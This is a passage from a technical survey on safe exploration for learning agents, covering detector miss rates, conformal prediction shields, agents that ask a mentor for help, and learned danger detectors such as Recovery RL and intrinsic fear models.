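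### How rare misses have to be

An agent can't keep a safety margin around a hazard that its detector misses. Suppose an agent meets 10,000 hazards and every miss is fatal. The detector can then miss only about one hazard in a million if the total risk is to stay at 1%, by the compounding formula from the first section.

Showing that a detector is this good takes a very long test. A detector with a true miss rate of one in a million has a probability of (1 − 10⁻⁶)^n of completing n independent trials without a miss, which falls to 5% at about three million trials. A designer who sees no misses in three million trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in a million. A test that allows one miss needs about 4.7 million trials. At one trial every ten seconds, three million trials take almost a year.

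Correlated errors invalidate this calculation. Suppose a detector never misses in clear weather but misses half of all hazards in fog, and one day in 200 is foggy. Its average miss rate is one in 400, which is 2,500 times the permitted rate. If the test runs 10,000 trials a day for 300 days, its three million trials sample only 300 days of weather. If the weather on each day is independent, there is a 22% chance that none of those days is foggy and the detector passes without a single miss.

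The first half of the calculation doesn't depend on independence, because 10,000 risks of one in a million add up to at most 1% even if the misses cluster. But the evidence doesn't establish that the rate is one in a million under the conditions the agent will meet.

Repeated readings also help less when their errors are correlated. If each reading independently misses 1% of hazards, three readings will all miss the same hazard only one time in a million. But if the missed 1% are hazards that fog hides completely, all three readings miss them, and the combined miss rate is still 1%.

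### Conformal prediction

A detector that reports how sure it is can be more useful than one that gives a single answer. Neural networks do report probabilities, but these may be wrong. Conformal prediction uses a test on labelled examples to turn them into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability 1 − α. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the standard recipe:

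1. Take n labelled examples that the network did not see in training. These are the calibration data.
2. Give each example a score that is higher the worse the network did. One choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, include every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

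For example, with 99 calibration images and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the prediction set includes every answer to which the network gives at least 30%. Suppose that for a new image, the network gives 55% to "left of the line", 35% to "on the line" and 10% to "right of the line". The set contains the first two.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the true answer. This proof requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to appear in any order. The guarantee holds even if the network is bad, but the sets will be larger.

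The coverage guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. If 2% of the images show the edge of a taxiway, the network could miss every one of them and still achieve 95% coverage. A designer can instead calibrate on dangerous cases alone. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* does this for a robot that might spill a bottle, using one score from each recorded spill to decide when an alarm should hand control to a fallback controller. The guarantee then limits the share of spills that the alarm misses, but the method requires recorded spills for calibration.

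Conformal prediction also needs many examples to guarantee a low miss rate. With n calibration examples, the smallest useful miss rate α is 1/(n + 1), because below that the prediction set has to include every possible answer. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a million would therefore take about a million calibration examples.

### A shield built from prediction sets

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses these sets to decide which actions an agent may take. The method starts with a shield for an agent that always knows its state. For every state and action, a program calculates the risk of failure within a few steps if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if this risk is at most λ. When the agent has only a camera image, conformal prediction turns the image into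 a set of possible states, and the agent may take only the actions that the shield allows in all of them.

Their case study was a system that keeps an aeroplane on the centre line of a taxiway, with a small simulated robot standing in for the plane. There were 15 states, each combining one of five positions across the taxiway with one of three headings. The robot could go straight, left or right. It carried out the chosen command 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The researchers placed it at random on the taxiway and collected 5,500 images, using 60% for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing.

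Suppose the robot is heading straight and its prediction set contains the far left and the far right of the taxiway. Turning left is disastrous in the first case, and turning right is disastrous in the second. Going straight still carries a 5% risk of immediately leaving the taxiway, so a strict shield blocks that too. The agent then has no permitted action. Scarbro and colleagues treat this as the end of a run and leave the designer to provide a fallback, such as stopping or calling a human.

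They tried coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. In the table below, the middle column is calculated from the 825 calibration images. The last column gives the highest possible chance that at least one of 30 prediction sets omits the true state, if each set meets its coverage level independently.

| Coverage | Calibration images above the threshold | Chance of a wrong set within 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
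| 95% | 40 | 79% |
| 99% | 7 | 26% |
| 99.5% | 3 | 14% |

A wrong prediction set doesn't always lead to an accident, since the action may still be safe. In calculations for runs of up to 30 steps, the conformal shield generally made failure less likely than a shield that trusted the network's best guess. Higher coverage reduced failures further, but it enlarged the sets, so the agent got stuck more often. At 95% coverage, the agent rarely got stuck and completed more runs than the agent without prediction sets. At higher coverage levels, it completed fewer, and failures fell partly because some runs ended early when the agent got stuck.

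The paper proves less than these results suggest. It guarantees the coverage of a prediction set for a new image from the same distribution as the calibration images. Scarbro and colleagues would also like to guarantee that, with probability 1 − α, each permitted action keeps the later risk below λ, assuming perfect perception from then on. They don't prove this, because the shielded agent encounters states at different frequencies from those in the calibration data.

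They do prove a limit for whole runs, but only for an agent with perfect perception that starts in a safe state and never gets stuck. Its risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value they tried, that limit is 96% over 30 steps.

Another weakness of the calculations is that they take the network's error rates from about 55 test images per state, which came from the same random placements as the calibration images. Even if the network made no mistakes on 55 images, its true error rate in that state could be 5%.

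### When exploration leaves the calibration data behind

An exploring agent deliberately goes to places it hasn't been, so its images soon stop resembling the calibration data. Suppose a network's prediction sets miss the true state 1% of the time in the middle of a taxiway and 40% of the time near the edge. If 95% of the calibration images come from the middle, the average miss rate is just under 3%, which is within a limit of 5%. If the agent then spends half its time near the edge, its miss rate rises to 20.5% because of its own behaviour, even though the camera and the weather haven't changed.

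Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration data with the shielded agent, rebuilding the shield and repeating. But each new shield changes the agent's behaviour again, and they leave open whether the process converges. The agent would also explore with a badly calibrated shield while collecting the data.

Another remedy is to measure the error rate separately for every state. In the example, the rates of 1% and 40% stay the same however often the agent visits each place. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use labelled data to compute an interval for the probability of each reading in each state. As the agent acts, their program tracks all the beliefs that these intervals allow. The shield permits an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under all of them.

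In their worked example, the agent is in state 1 or state 2 and gives state 1 a probability between 40% and 60%. It then receives a reading that occurs 70% to 90% of the time in state 1 and 20% to 40% of the time in state 2. The lowest possible new probability for state 1 is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%,

and the highest is 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1 and the shield requires 60%, the shield blocks it.

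This approach can permit more actions than a shield based on belief supports, which can never rule out a state if every reading is possible everywhere. The guarantee covers a finite number of steps and holds if every interval contains the true rate, which the designer can make as likely as desired. The approach needs a known transition law and enough labelled data from every state, including the dangerous ones. Because all the intervals must be correct at once, each must be wider. With 15 states and 15 possible readings, showing that a particular misreading happens less than once in a million times in a given state would take about nine million trials without that misreading, compared with three million if only that interval had to be correct. Scarbro and Mangal report that the version with the proof is too slow for their largest problems.

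Separate error rates don't help with fog, because fog changes the rates. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish such changes from those caused by the agent's own behaviour. Their intervals allow for some variation, but not for weather that raises a miss rate from near zero to one half. The model also treats errors at successive steps as independent. A robot facing glare that makes its camera err at every step could therefore become more and more confident in the wrong state.

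A designer can also limit how far the agent departs from the behaviour that produced the data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy whose risk is known to be acceptable and a new policy expected to earn more reward. It caps the new policy's probability of choosing each action at a multiple of the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the safe policy takes a shortcut 1% of the time and the new one would take it 50% of the time. If the multiple is five, the cap lowers the 50% to 5%, and rescaling raises it to about 9%.

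The program chooses the cap by reweighting the safe policy's records. Each recorded shortcut counts about nine times, because the agent would take nine times as many. It starts with a low cap and raises it until the estimated risk, including a cautious allowance for the next case, would exceed the limit α. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then at most α plus a term that depends on how much the cap would change if one record were replaced. In practice, their program has to approximate the weights.

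This answers the objection only for changes in how the agent acts, not in the situations it faces. The proof requires the distribution of situations to stay stable, but a robot's actions determine what it sees next. The agent also can't take any action that the safe policy never takes, because five times a probability of zero is zero. The experiments tolerated far more failure than would be acceptable for a robot that a crash may destroy. In one, a program designed sequences in a simulation of protein engineering, where each infeasible sequence wasted one attempt. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. Limits above 60% slightly improved the final result because the program wasted fewer attempts.

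All these remedies need examples from the kind of place the agent is about to enter. Without them, the agent can treat the place as dangerous, which is safe but ends exploration there, or get the missing information from someone who knows the place.

### What false alarms cost

Making the alarm more sensitive nearly always reduces misses, but it also causes more false alarms. Suppose a detector's reading averages 0 in front of free space and 4 in front of a hazard, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The detector sounds an alarm when the reading exceeds a threshold, and the agent never enters a place that triggers the alarm.

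| Threshold | Hazards missed | False alarms | Chance of crossing ten free places in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 79% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 16% | 18% |
| 0 | 0.003% | 50% | 0.1% |
| −0.75 | 0.0001% | 77% | Less than one in a million |

In the last row, the miss rate is one in a million, but the agent can hardly move. The conformal shield can also leave the agent stuck when coverage is higher.

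If the agent responds to an alarm by looking again until the alarm stays silent, it will eventually get a silent reading in front of a real hazard. With a threshold of 1, this happens within 1,000 looks about 74% of the time. Averaging a fixed number of readings works much better. The average of four independent readings has half the noise of a single reading, so a threshold of about 1.6 gives the same miss rate of one in a million, with false alarms in only 0.06% of free places. This again depends on independent errors, so averaging four photographs taken in the same fog would help little.

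Some false alarms also persist. If a shadow across the only doorway to a room sets off the detector on every look, the agent stays out of the room. Someone can still inspect the doorway later and correct the map, but if the detector misses a fatal state and the agent enters it, a correction comes too late for that agent.

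## Asking a mentor who knows what is safe

A mentor who knows a room can clear up a false alarm, such as the shadow across its doorway. Asking a mentor also lets the agent tell the trap world from the prize world. A mentor who knows which world they are in takes the untried action only in the prize world, so the agent can find out by asking once, without having an accident or needing a sensor that detects the danger.

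But a mentor's time is limited. A program can run a baseline policy at every step, but a surgical robot would be of little use if it had to ask a surgeon about every movement. So the agent should be about as safe as its mentor while asking on a smaller and smaller share of steps.

### Survival as a product of chances

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that acts over T rounds. In round t, the agent observes an input x_t, a list of n numbers that describes its situation. It then either chooses an action y_t itself or asks the mentor, who follows a fixed policy π. If it asks, it sees the mentor's action, and that action takes effect.

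The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of all the payoffs is therefore the probability of surviving the whole run. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own:

R_T = Π μ_t(x_t, π(x_t)) − Π μ_t(x_t, y_t).

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

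Most guarantees in online learning only require the average regret per round to approach zero, which isn't enough here. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent runs a 1/√T risk of dying in each of T rounds. This risk approaches zero as T grows, but with 10,000 rounds it is 1% per round, and the agent's chance of surviving them all is less than one in 10^43. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero.

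The total risk is smaller when the planned run is longer. The designer chooses the run's length, T, beforehand, and a larger T makes the agent more careful from the first round. The total can't shrink during a run, since the agent can't undo a risk it has already taken.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

Some mentors are too hard to learn from. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions the agent asks grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as T increases. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly dies where the mentor would certainly survive, even though similar inputs carry similar risks.

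In the proof, the input is a number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The proof divides this range into f equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe, and nothing outside the section indicates which. The other action is safe at the section's edges, but its risk rises to L/(2f) in the middle. The constant L limits how quickly risk can change.

Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 of the sections, and about 900,000 inputs fall in them. It can only guess there, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong action has an average risk of 0.000025, so the risks add up to 11.25. The agent's chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

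The proof works only if the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds. If there were as many sections as rounds, mistakes would do so little harm that an agent that was wrong every time would still have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

The result holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance, because the mentor's policy follows no pattern from one section to the next.

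### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. They also assume what they call local generalization, which the impossible case satisfies too:

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The assumption is that an agent facing input x is almost as likely to survive if it copies the mentor's action from a similar input x′ as if it takes the mentor's action for x. SafeMDP made a related assumption about a measured safety value, but its designer had to know L. Here the agent doesn't need to know L, although its risk depends on L.

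The VC dimension of a policy class is one measure of how hard the class is to learn. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. In the impossible case, this number grows with the number of sections. If it stays fixed, the agent can learn as long as the inputs are spread out, meaning that no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If an adversary can choose each exact input, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure.

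Suppose a delivery robot reaches a ford every day and can cross or take a detour. Its gauge shows a water level between 0 and 1 metre. The robot knows that the mentor crosses when the water is below some cut-off, but it doesn't know the cut-off. The class of possible cut-off policies has a VC dimension of 1. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary could always choose the next water level between the highest at which the mentor is known to cross and the lowest at which the mentor is known to take the detour.

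The algorithm gives a weight to each candidate policy in a finite list that approximates the class. In each round, it does the following:

1. With a small probability p, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a candidate at random in proportion to the weights and looks up that candidate's action.
3. It compares the input with earlier unfamiliar inputs for which the mentor chose the same action. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor and records the answer.
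4. If one is close enough, it takes the candidate's action.

Suppose the mentor's cut-off is 0.52 metres, L is 1 per metre, and levels within 0.05 metres count as close. The robot has recorded "cross" at 0.30 and "detour" at 0.70. These are four later rounds in which it doesn't ask at random:

| Level | Candidate's action | Nearest record with that action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 m | Cross | 0.02 m away | Crosses, as the mentor would |
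| 0.50 m | Cross | 0.20 m away | Asks and records "cross" |
| 0.66 m | Cross | 0.16 m away | Asks and records "detour" |
| 0.53 m | Cross | 0.03 m away | Crosses by mistake |

At 0.66 metres, the robot asks the mentor even though it has a record only 0.04 metres away, because that record is for the other action. At 0.53 metres, it takes an action the mentor wouldn't, but by local generalization this adds at most 3% to its risk. The weights make such mistakes rare, and the distance test limits the risk each one adds.

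For longer runs, the algorithm uses a shorter distance and a smaller p. The table below applies the formulas from the proof to the ford, assuming all water levels are equally likely. The figures are upper limits on expected values.

| Planned rounds | Distance that counts as close | Rounds with a question | Mistakes | Added risk over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 mm | 12% | 2,700 | 27% |
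| 1 billion | 0.001 mm | 3.4% | 36,000 | 3.6% |
| 1 trillion | 0.00001 mm | 1.0% | 450,000 | 0.45% |

The number of mistakes rises, but the risk each one adds falls faster. With n features and T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, the total added risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With ten features instead of one, the share of rounds with a question shrinks only as T^(−1/42). Even ignoring constants, that share would take 10^84 rounds to fall to 1%.

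This result requires local generalization. If any departure from the mentor's action were immediately fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that avoiding every mistake is impossible, even with a learnable class and spread-out inputs.

### When actions have permanent effects

This model covers survival but not reward, and it evaluates both the agent and the mentor from the states the agent's actions have led to. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions permanently change its situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a follow-up by the same researchers and Juan Liévano-Karim, shows that it can.

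The setting is a Markov decision process that may have infinitely many states and no way back from some of them. Nobody resets the agent. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward in a separate run from the same starting point, minus the agent's, so an irreversible mistake adds to regret at every later step.

Local generalization now applies to transitions. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a state at distance d, the probability that the next state lies in any given set changes by at most L · d. The algorithm is much the same as before and needs no extra component for earning reward.

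To see why, imagine the agent and the mentor starting in the same state. They stay together as long as the agent acts like the mentor, and each mistake separates them with a probability of at most L · d. If these probabilities add up to 1% over 10,000 steps, the two separate with a probability of at most 1%. If they separate, the agent loses at most 10,000 units of reward, so the expected loss is at most 100, or 0.01 per step.

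The paper proves this by splitting the regret into two parts. One measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and the other measures how much worse its actions are in the states it reaches. Their sum is at most T + 1 times the bound on the total payoff lost in the survival problem.

For n features, both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from a logarithmic factor in the regret. The average regret and the share of steps with a question therefore approach zero. With one feature, both totals grow as T^(3/4). The 2024 algorithm's number of questions grows faster, as T^(5/6), but its added risk also falls faster, as T^(−1/3) instead of T^(−1/4).

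The theorem guarantees the mentor's level of reward, not the highest possible. The agent doesn't use the rewards it receives, so it has no reason to look for a shorter route if the mentor always takes an unnecessary detour. Progress is also slow when there are many features. With ten, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks as T^(−1/22) over T steps, which is still 53% after a million steps, ignoring constant factors. The paper suggests that a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions.

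### Agents that reason about the mentor

An agent can do better than its mentor if it also learns how the world works. Several researchers have studied Bayesian agents, which start with a probability for each possible world and each possible mentor, and update these probabilities with experience.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a finite list of hypotheses about a world with finitely many states, each describing the transitions and the mentor's behavior. The mentor must never take an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run, and must take the best action with probability above some ε. The mentor can otherwise be quite poor, and can even act at random where all actions are safe.

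The agent regularly draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If not, it lets the mentor act.

Suppose a robot has to choose between two bridges, the left one offering a shorter route, and considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, both bridges hold, and the mentor goes left 20% of the time. Under the second, the left bridge would collapse, so the mentor always goes right. The robot would like to go left but can't rule out the second hypothesis, so it lets the mentor choose. If the mentor goes left once, the second hypothesis is ruled out and the robot can use the shorter route from then on. If the mentor goes right 18 times in a row, the probability of the first hypothesis falls below 2%. A robot with a 2% threshold then discards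 the first hypothesis and stops asking.

With other hypotheses, the agent could discard the true one by bad luck and then take a fatal action, so the guarantee allows a small chance of failure. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the agent's planning horizon, where γ is the discount factor. Kosoy proves that the regret, as a share of the highest possible reward, shrinks as H^(−1/4), while the number of questions grows roughly as H^(1/4).

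The bound also contains a factor that grows at least as fast as N^(3/2) for N hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, four actions and a mentor who takes the best action just over 10% of the time, the bound guarantees regret below 10% only when H exceeds 300 billion steps, even if its unspecified constant is 1.

Cohen and colleagues follow their result on asymptotically optimal exploration by proposing an agent called Mentee, which works in any environment whose probabilities a program can compute. Mentee doesn't need to see the full state, because its beliefs can depend on the whole history of actions and observations. It estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for one step, two steps and so on, and is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more. The estimate also includes what it expected to learn a few steps earlier, so it tends to let the mentor finish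 a longer demonstration.

Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it hands control to the mentor approaches zero over time. Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. In a test on a grid with traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than both the mentor and three agents that explored on their own.

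Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, however, that only the exploration is safe. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises expected reward and may enter a fatal state because it generalised wrongly from what it had seen.

### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe a pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. To choose its own actions, the agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their total probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

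Suppose β is 95% and three models have probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%. The agent keeps the first two. An untried button has a value of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, while a familiar button has a value of 0.5 in both. The pessimistic agent presses the familiar button. An agent that maximised expected value would press the untried one, which is worth at least 0.6.

To decide whether to ask, the pessimistic agent samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs. It asks if the sampled mentor's value in the sampled world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. As with Mentee, the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking approaches zero.

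The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For such an event E, the agent probably never causes it for the first time by an action of its own. The probability that it keeps to this rule forever is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model. The constant c is the prior probability of an imagined model divided by w. The imagined model is identical to the true one until E happens, after which every reward is zero.

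Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so no observation can make the imagined one less likely relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the imagined model in its set, so any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another action or, if every action has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor. In the negative theorem on asymptotically optimal agents, the imagined outcome was a heaven rather than a hell, so the agent tried everything.

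The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. But the agent's set of models must include one that can detect E from the agent's own history, and the β needed depends on how probable that model is. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. A designer who hasn't thought of an event can't calculate c for it. Having only the mentor act at first can help by making the true model more probable before the agent takes over.

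The theorem doesn't count events that happen while the mentor is in control, which matters for lead-to-fatal states. Suppose the agent drives the car on the icy plateau too fast towards the cliff. Shortly before the edge, every action leads over it, so the agent hands over to the mentor, who can't stop the car either. The car goes over the cliff, but the theorem doesn't count the fall. To prevent this, the theorem has to cover an earlier event, the moment the fall becomes unavoidable, and some model has to be able to detect that moment.

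A pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½. The agent learns to choose the higher reward more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an idealized design, since the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models. They also give no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

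### When danger looks familiar

An agent that asks only about unfamiliar inputs gets no help with a danger that looks familiar. Suppose a flood washes away the bed of the ford but leaves the water level at 0.30 metres. The robot has a record of "cross" at that level, so it crosses. The algorithm by Plaut and colleagues also asks at random, but in only 10% of cases in a run of a million rounds.

A mentor who can see the river bed doesn't solve this problem, because in all of these models the mentor's choice depends only on information that the agent also has. If the mentor sees more, they answer "cross" on one day and "detour" on another for the same gauge reading, and no policy in the agent's class can match those answers. If the mentor sees only the gauge, a policy in the class can match the answers, but the mentor may be wrong about the river bed too. The theorem still holds, because it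 guarantees only that the agent will be almost as safe as the mentor.

Errors in the gauge cause a similar problem. For a run of a million rounds, the robot treats levels as close if they differ by at most 0.1 millimetres. If each reading can be off by a centimetre, two identical readings may come from levels two centimetres apart. A mistake could then add 2% to the risk instead of 0.01%, and since the robot may make up to 2,700 mistakes, the guarantee would be worthless.

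The choice of features matters too. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of 3 and 3.1 millimetre spots on an X-ray, which would normally carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a description based on size alone would make two very different cases look alike. The agent needs a detector that measures unfamiliarity as if it used the right description, but the agent doesn't need that description itself. The paper compares this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

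Bayesian agents have the same difficulty, even though they don't measure distance. Kosoy's agent must know exactly which state it is in. If a sound bridge and a rotten one look like the same state, the agent may learn that the mentor crosses the sound one and then step onto the rotten one. For the pessimistic agent to be safe, crossing the washed-out ford has to count as an unprecedented event. If the agent's history is the same as on an ordinary day, no model can distinguish the two crossings, so the ordinary crossing already counts as a precedent.

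### What the mentor has to see, and how quickly

The theorems make different demands on the agent and the mentor:

| Source | What the agent needs | What the mentor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Exact distances between inputs and a learnable class of policies | A fixed policy based on the input, safe enough to copy |
| *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* | The same, with the full state as input | The same, and good enough at the task |
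| Kosoy | The exact state and a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | No irreversible mistakes, and some chance of the best action in every state |
| Cohen and colleagues | A prior that includes the true environment and the mentor's policy | Safe behaviour whenever the agent hands over |
| Cohen and Hutter | The same, and a model that can detect the event | Never causes the event, even from states the agent has led to |

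These mentors only have to act safely themselves, which can be much easier than judging the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions because they would never think of it, even if they couldn't recognise it as dangerous. Such a person could be a good mentor but a poor supervisor, because a supervisor has to watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong.

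The mentor has to cope with the situations the agent gets into. A driver who never speeds on ice may not know how to control a car that is already sliding. By the time the agent asks, the mentor may also have lost options that were available a few seconds earlier.

All the theorems assume that the answer arrives within the same step, before anything else changes. In a moving vehicle, the mentor's response time adds to the reaction delay. A car that needs 25 metres to stop from 10 m/s needs 75 metres if it holds that speed for the five seconds a remote operator takes to answer. The car can avoid the extra 50 metres by braking first and asking once it has stopped. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so it has to ask while it still has enough clear air to circle until the answer comes.

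## Danger detectors learned during training

An agent that has to act before a mentor can answer must recognise danger by itself. Without a warning signal or a model of where its actions lead, it can still learn what usually comes before a failure, as long as it has examples of failures.

The barrier function of Castellano and colleagues uses a table to record which actions are dangerous in each state. A table doesn't work with camera images, because the agent will almost never see exactly the same image twice. A neural network can estimate the risk in a new image from similar ones, but no known constant limits how wrong this estimate can be. In SafeMDP, the constant L provides such a limit.

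### Estimating the probability of failure

Let c_t be 1 if the state s_t is fatal and 0 otherwise. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a network to satisfy the equation

Q(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 − c_t) · γ_risk · E[Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})],

where the average E covers the possible next states and the actions that the agent's current policy would choose there. If γ_risk is 1, Q is the probability that the agent ever fails if it takes action a_t and then follows its policy. If γ_risk is below 1, later failures count for less.

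After each step, the program compares the two sides of the equation and adjusts the network to bring them closer. As with the barrier function, information about danger spreads backwards from each failure to the states before it, so the network can learn to recognise lead-to-fatal states.

The discount factor, γ_risk, determines how early the detector recognises states from which failure is certain. If failure is n steps away, the estimated risk is γ_risk^n. Suppose the car on the icy plateau is travelling at 20 m/s and needs 200 metres to stop, but starts braking 190 metres from the edge. It will go over about 16 seconds later. With one step per second and γ_risk = 0.8, the estimated risk when braking starts is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, so a threshold of 10% wouldn't raise an alarm. With γ_risk = 0.99, the estimate is 85%.

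But when Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the estimates for simple navigation tasks, too high a discount factor spread the apparent danger over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart.

The estimate also depends on the policy. A poor policy may often crash from a state that a better policy could easily escape, so a high estimate doesn't prove that a state is lead-to-fatal.

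### Why a network forgets rare failures

An agent that learns to avoid failures stops producing examples of them. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed that this causes deep Q-networks, which estimate the return of each action with a neural network, to repeat those failures. Once the agent avoids a fatal state, that state makes up a shrinking share of the training data. The network's estimates for it drift, and eventually the agent returns to it. A large penalty doesn't prevent this, because its effect on the estimates is lost as well.

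The simplest demonstration is a player on a hill, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move takes the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so it is highest near the right-hand edge, but a player who goes past either edge falls off. The player can solve the problem by turning back above a certain position. The deep Q-network learned a good policy at first, but with further training it ended up always moving right.

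Lipton and colleagues add a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe will happen within k steps. After each catastrophe, the program stores the k states before it in a permanent danger memory, and it keeps other states in a safe memory. It draws half of the fear model's training examples from each memory, so the network keeps training on dangerous states even as catastrophes become rare.

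This sampling makes the output differ from the actual probability of failure. Suppose 1% of all stored states are in the danger memory, and a certain kind of state makes up the same share of both memories. The fear model gives that kind of state a risk of 50%, although only 1% of visits to it led to a catastrophe.

### Penalising, blocking or replacing an action

Lipton and colleagues use the fear model's prediction as a penalty. When the program updates the estimated return of an action, it subtracts λF, where F is the model's prediction for the next state and λ is a weight. With λ = 40, all the agents on the hill stopped falling off within 14 runs.

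Enough reward can still outweigh this penalty. Lipton and colleagues also tested the method on Atari games with λ = 0.5, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, agents with the fear model lost fewer lives and scored higher than ordinary agents. In Seaquest, they also scored higher but lost lives about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agents may have had a strong incentive to trade lives for points.

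A threshold is a more direct way to use the prediction. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the policy proposes an action, and the program accepts it only if its estimated risk is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V).

χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode, and V is the failure rate in the most recent batch of episodes. If a proposed action does not pass, the policy proposes another. If none of 100 proposals passes, the program takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

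With γ = 0.99, χ = 3% and V = 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the agent has been failing in more than 3% of episodes, the threshold is negative. No probability can be that low, so the program always falls back on the proposal with the lowest estimated risk. An untrained agent is likely to fail this often, and its risk estimates are also at their worst.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore make the estimates deliberately high. Their training procedure raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the recorded data. An action that the policy favours but has seldom tried thus gets a higher risk estimate. But this adjustment uses only states that the agent has already visited. In a new state, the network has to extrapolate, and its estimate may be too low. If training raises the estimates too far, the agent rejects almost every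 action.

Recovery RL has a task policy, which learns to earn reward, and a recovery policy, which learns to reduce the estimated risk. If the estimated risk of the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action, rather than the task policy proposing another one. The recovery policy can be a network that outputs an action directly, or it can plan ahead with a learned model of how the robot moves. Planning worked much better than the network when a simulated robot arm had to lift one block without toppling the others. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning is less sensitive to errors in the risk estimates.

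After such a switch, the program records the outcome as the result of the action the task policy proposed, not the one the robot carried out. The task policy then learns that its risky proposals lead to an intervention. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

### Failures before and during exploration

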